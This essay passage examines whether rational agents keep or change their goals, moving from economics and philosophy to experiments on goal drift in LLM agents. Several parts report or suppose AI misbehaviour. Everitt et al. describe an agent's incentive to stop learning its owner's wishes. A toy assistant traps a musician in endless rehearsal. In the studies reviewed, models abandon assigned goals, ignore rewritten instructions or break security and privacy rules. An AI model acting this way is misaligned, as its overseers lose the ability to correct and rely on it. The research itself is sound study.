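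Southan and colleagues don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and one of them accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. A forecast like Omohundro's could therefore be right even if no rule of rationality supports it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving desires, even in agents whose desires are selected at random. This bias is a tendency across many possible agents, so it is compatible with Ronya giving up cake.

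### Keeping a single function

An apparent change of goal poses no problem if the agent had the same goal all along. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an online discussion, concerns an agent that wants cups until 1 January and paperclips afterwards. One participant suggests that it could have a single preference throughout, for cups before that date and paperclips after it. We could test this by watching what the agent does in December. An agent with that preference will buy wire for paperclips while it is on sale, whereas an agent that now wants only cups, and judges the future by that goal, won't spend anything on wire and will try to stop the change.

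Economists usually stop investigating when they reach a difference in tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) suggested that economists should instead assume that tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, and look for changes in people's circumstances.

Stigler and Becker's main example is Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. They suppose that a listener's utility depends on how much appreciation she gets from music, not on how many hours she listens. Appreciation depends on both her time and her skill, and she gains skill by listening. Suppose an hour gives a beginner 1 unit of appreciation and an experienced listener 3. With experience, a unit takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour, so she listens more even though her utility function hasn't changed, just as she might buy more apples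 if they became cheaper.

Each use of heroin makes later doses less effective. If a user's first dose gives her 10 units of euphoria and later doses only 4 each, she might go from one dose a day to two. She then takes twice as much heroin but gets only 8 units a day, down from 10. An observer who counts doses would think she had acquired a taste for heroin, but she wanted euphoria all along, and each unit of it now takes more heroin.

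The claim that tastes never change risks being as empty as the utility function that merely listed an agent's acts, because anyone can explain away any change in behaviour by inventing a hidden skill. Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their hypothesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by its usefulness. It does yield predictions, for instance that a rise in price should only slightly reduce addicts' use of harmful goods such as heroin, but greatly reduce the consumption of goods that people enjoy more with practice. The approach works best where, as with music, we have independent evidence that a skill has grown.

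An agent can also have a single utility function and be uncertain about which outcomes that function favors. Suppose a machine's owner wants either paperclips or cakes, and the machine thinks each equally likely. It can make 10 paperclips or 15 cakes tomorrow, and each item is worth 1 if the owner wants it and 0 if not. Without asking the owner, the machine should make cakes, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. If it asks first, it can make whichever the owner wants, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5. The machine should therefore ask. The answer may change what it does, but its utility function, which values whatever the owner wants, stays the same.

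Suppose the programmers instead give the machine the goal of making paperclips, with a rule that changes the goal to cakes if the owner asks for cakes. Judged by the machine's current goal, not asking the owner is worth 10. Asking is worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because there is a 50% chance that the owner will choose cakes, which are worth 0 under the current goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent of this kind will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

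A machine that is unsure what its owner wants is uncertain about a fact, and it can ask the owner. It is less clear what a person is uncertain about when she wonders what she values. If she comes to love opera at fifty, we could say that she discovered a value she had always had, or that her values changed. It is hard to see how these descriptions differ unless something about her at twenty made the first one true.

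### Choosing for a different self

Other philosophers accept that values really change. Theorists who study sequences of choices often treat a person as a series of selves, or "timeslices", whose preferences may differ. The present self makes the choice, but *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* questions whether that is a good reason to judge everything from the present self's standpoint.

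In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose a woman saved for years to buy a flat in the city, and loves city life now. She could take over a farm, and expects that she would grow to love farming.

| | Past self | Present self | The self she would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
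| Stay in the city | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Move to the farm | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If only her present self counts, she stays in the city, which scores 8 to the farm's 4. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.2 and her future self 0.8, the farm scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 and the city still scores 8, so she moves. If she then reduces her future self's weight to 0.6 and gives the other 0.2 to her past self, the city scores 8.2 and the farm 7.2, so she stays.

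This method covers a wide range of attitudes to change, but the woman still has to choose the weights. She also needs a common scale for her different selves, which raises the same difficulty as comparing two patients. If we multiplied the farming self's utilities by 0.4, that self would have the same preferences but would rate the farm at 4 and the city at 3.2. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the city would then score higher than the farm, by 4.16 to 4. And if future selves count for nearly everything, the woman has a reason to use the hedonistic agent's trick and take a drug that would make her delighted with any life.

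In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, can't be imagined properly by anyone who hasn't had them, and may also change what a person cares about most. The woman could at least put a number on life as a farmer, but someone facing one of these choices can't assign a utility to what the experience would be like. Pettigrew replies that she can be uncertain about her future utilities, as she is about the weather, and average over the possibilities using other people's reports. Paul worries that someone who chose this way would be replacing her own perspective with statistics about strangers. Paul suggests that we choose instead by whether we want to discover who we would become. That is a good reason for some choices, but a parent who regrets having children has also made a discovery, and it seems sensible to ask beforehand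 how common such regret is.

Pettigrew and Paul both describe a single choice followed by a change. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), instead describes people who work gradually towards a value they can't yet fully grasp. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student might bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony, but she hopes eventually to listen for the music's sake, and she'd be disappointed if she got only the chocolate and a good grade. Callard calls the student's reason for taking the class *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't yet have.

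Stigler and Becker would say Callard's music student is investing in skill to get more of something she already wants. That may be true of someone who likes music and wants to hear it better. But this student doesn't yet know what appreciating music is like, and she sees her indifference as a shortcoming. A utility function can include a term for "becoming someone who loves music", but that term would have the same value if a pill made her love bad music and she couldn't tell. She is relying on better judgement than she has now, and her present utility function doesn't contain that judgement.

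### Reasoning about ends

People also revise their goals by thinking about them. David Hume held that reason can only find means to the ends that our passions supply. *Gift Game Metatheory* points out that game theory adopts this restriction, which keeps its models simple, but objects that reason must also play some part in evaluating ends.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people couldn't sensibly evaluate ends and means separately, because nobody can judge how good an end is without considering what it takes to get there and what else will result. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people start burning down houses whenever they want roast pork. Expected utility theory can easily accommodate the story by treating "roast pork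 and no house" as a bad outcome. It is harder to accommodate Dewey's further claim that our ends are provisional, and that we revise them as we learn what pursuing them involves.

*Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* points out that we often pursue a goal without having decided whether we want it for its own sake. Environmental agencies, for example, treat biodiversity as an end, but a philosopher might ask what it is good for. If the agencies have no answer, a utility function with a separate term for biodiversity is more definite than the goal it is supposed to represent.

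Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), describes one way to make a goal more definite. Suppose a doctor wants to be both honest with her patients and kind to them, and the two goals conflict when the news is bad. She could weigh one against the other, or she could decide that the honesty she cares about is never deceiving a patient and always answering questions, so she can let the patient decide how much to hear. Richardson calls this second approach *specification*, and thinks we should judge a specification by how well it fits with the rest of what we value. In Yudkowsky's system, she would be rewriting the utility function, and Choose can't do this because it needs a utility function before it can run.

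In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz argues that we can use ordinary reasoning about means to choose ends. He calls a goal *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, if we can achieve it only by acquiring other goals. For example, someone might want a career to devote herself to. She compares medicine and teaching as ways of meeting that goal, and chooses medicine. Once she is a doctor, she wants to heal people for its own sake, so she has acquired a final end by choosing a means. This explains how a person could rationally adopt a new final end, but the reasoning always starts from an earlier one, such as wanting something to live for.

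### Means that become ends

The doctor chose to acquire a new end, but people often acquire one without deciding to. Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI and agency, argues that human values normally develop this way, and that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is therefore confused. He compares the distinction to sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which the organism exists to pass on.

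The genes for chlorophyll have no special status in evolution, but they hardly ever change, because they came early and many later genes came to depend on them. Any replacement would have to avoid breaking all of those later genes. The chlorophyll genes can look like terminal goals because they are so stable and because the plant's other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Ngo thinks people similarly start with a few early values, find strategies for satisfying them, and then build further strategies on those. A strategy becomes hard to remove when many others depend on it. He would describe a person's goals by how much power each has over the others and how easily it could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

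Several commenters on his post objected. One pointed out that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach for her health will stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, but someone who likes the taste has no reason to. The example of the earthquake that destroyed the shop's chocolate uses the same test, which seems to identify a real difference, even if many goals fall somewhere in between. Another objection was that Ngo's account makes bad predictions, since people do some jobs for decades without growing to love them, and love other activities the first time they try them.

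A third commenter preferred to compare goals to a company. The founders hire managers, who hire more staff, and the founders can fire anyone who stops being useful. But some employees become hard to remove, and the company may end up serving their interests. The commenter accepted that values may often develop like this, but doubted that it was desirable, and suggested that the founders should prevent it if they could do so with no downside. Ngo answered a similar challenge by saying that an agent can't create new goals without making them partly terminal, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The disagreement depends on this claim, which he supported only with the comparison. The woman who set out for chocolate seems to be a counterexample, since she adopted "get to the shop" as a goal and dropped it as soon as she heard the news.

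People have reasons to hold on to goals they have chosen. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that persistence saves mental effort, protects a goal from distractions and keeps people motivated when rewards are distant. Bratman gave similar reasons for sticking to plans. A goal that persists for such reasons might outlast its original purpose even if the person never came to value it for its own sake.

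Mistaking a means for an end can do a lot of damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with an example that has three situations, which we can think of as three kinds of day in a musician's life. Ordinary days are worth 0 to her, and on one in a hundred of them an invitation arrives. She rehearses the next day, which is worth −1, and gives a concert the day after, which is worth 20. A full cycle lasts 102 days on average and brings her 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a day.

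Suppose an AI assistant manages her diary and wrongly believes that she values a day of rehearsal at 1. It calculates that the normal cycle is worth (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 a day, and that rehearsing for ever is worth 1 a day. It therefore keeps her in rehearsal permanently, and she gets −1 a day, the worst possible result. The mistake about rehearsals was small compared with the value of a concert, but the assistant can repeat a rehearsal every day, but not a concert. Ng and colleagues' safe bonuses avoid this problem because they reward only changes of situation, so a day that begins and ends in rehearsal earns no bonus.

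An assistant that learned from the musician's choices could easily make this mistake. A common method is to show people pairs of short episodes and assume that they choose the one they enjoy more. But people also consider the situation each episode leaves them in, and the musician will choose a rehearsal over an idle day because a concert follows. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and every comparison covers a single step from the same starting point, the method learns the value function and treats it as the utility of each situation.

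### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep to their goals during long tasks. They call departures *goal drift*, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists as a known failure of such agents. In most experiments, the goal is a sentence in the agent's instructions, and the underlying model doesn't change during the test. Drift therefore means that the agent's behaviour stops following the instruction, which could happen for several reasons.

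Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 rounds of trading, the models received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch to it. The drift score is the drop in the share of money that a model invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

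When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding an instruction to ignore everything else almost eliminated drift.

A second test measured whether models would come to treat a means as an end. Each model had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though after 64 rounds it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All the models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

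Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. Filling the gap with a single repeated word produced little drift, so distance from the instructions alone doesn't explain it. Replacing the model's own earlier responses with random text produced more drift, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the models had something more like a habit than a new goal. But when asked at the end of the hardest test, GPT-4o mini usually described a different goal from the one it had been given.

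*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models from 2025. Under pressure alone, these showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, giving it a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer record that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 returned fully within ten rounds. Many of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had inherited.

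Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. When the researchers rewrote the instructions after 15 rounds to reverse the goal, both models consistently kept pursuing the old one. Most models recovered well from a bad record in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first. But that task mainly involved sorting a queue, and each emergency room experiment had only five runs, compared with ten for trading.

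A drift score doesn't show what went wrong. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal is no longer in the material the model is working from, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is still there but the model loses track of which object the goal concerns. Neither involves a new goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a closer parallel to a means becoming an end. An agent in a grid reliably fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's route.

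The direction of drift can depend on a model's existing values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others sacrificed these for speed, convenience or usefulness. In half of the experiments, comments in the code included arguments against the rule. Each experiment had ten runs.

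GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put speed before security, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It showed no such drift when the rule and the comments were reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped following rules that went against privacy or put convenience before security, mostly when comments encouraged it to. By contrast, comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule that protected privacy.

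These results could reflect a change of goal, but they also fit a fixed goal and new information, as in Stigler and Becker's account of music. Some of the comments claimed that auditors had found a serious breach or that the legal department had issued new orders. A model that had always given some weight to security might believe these claims and break the rule because of them. Telling the model afterwards that the comments were false would help separate the two explanations. If only its beliefs had changed, it should go back to following the rule.
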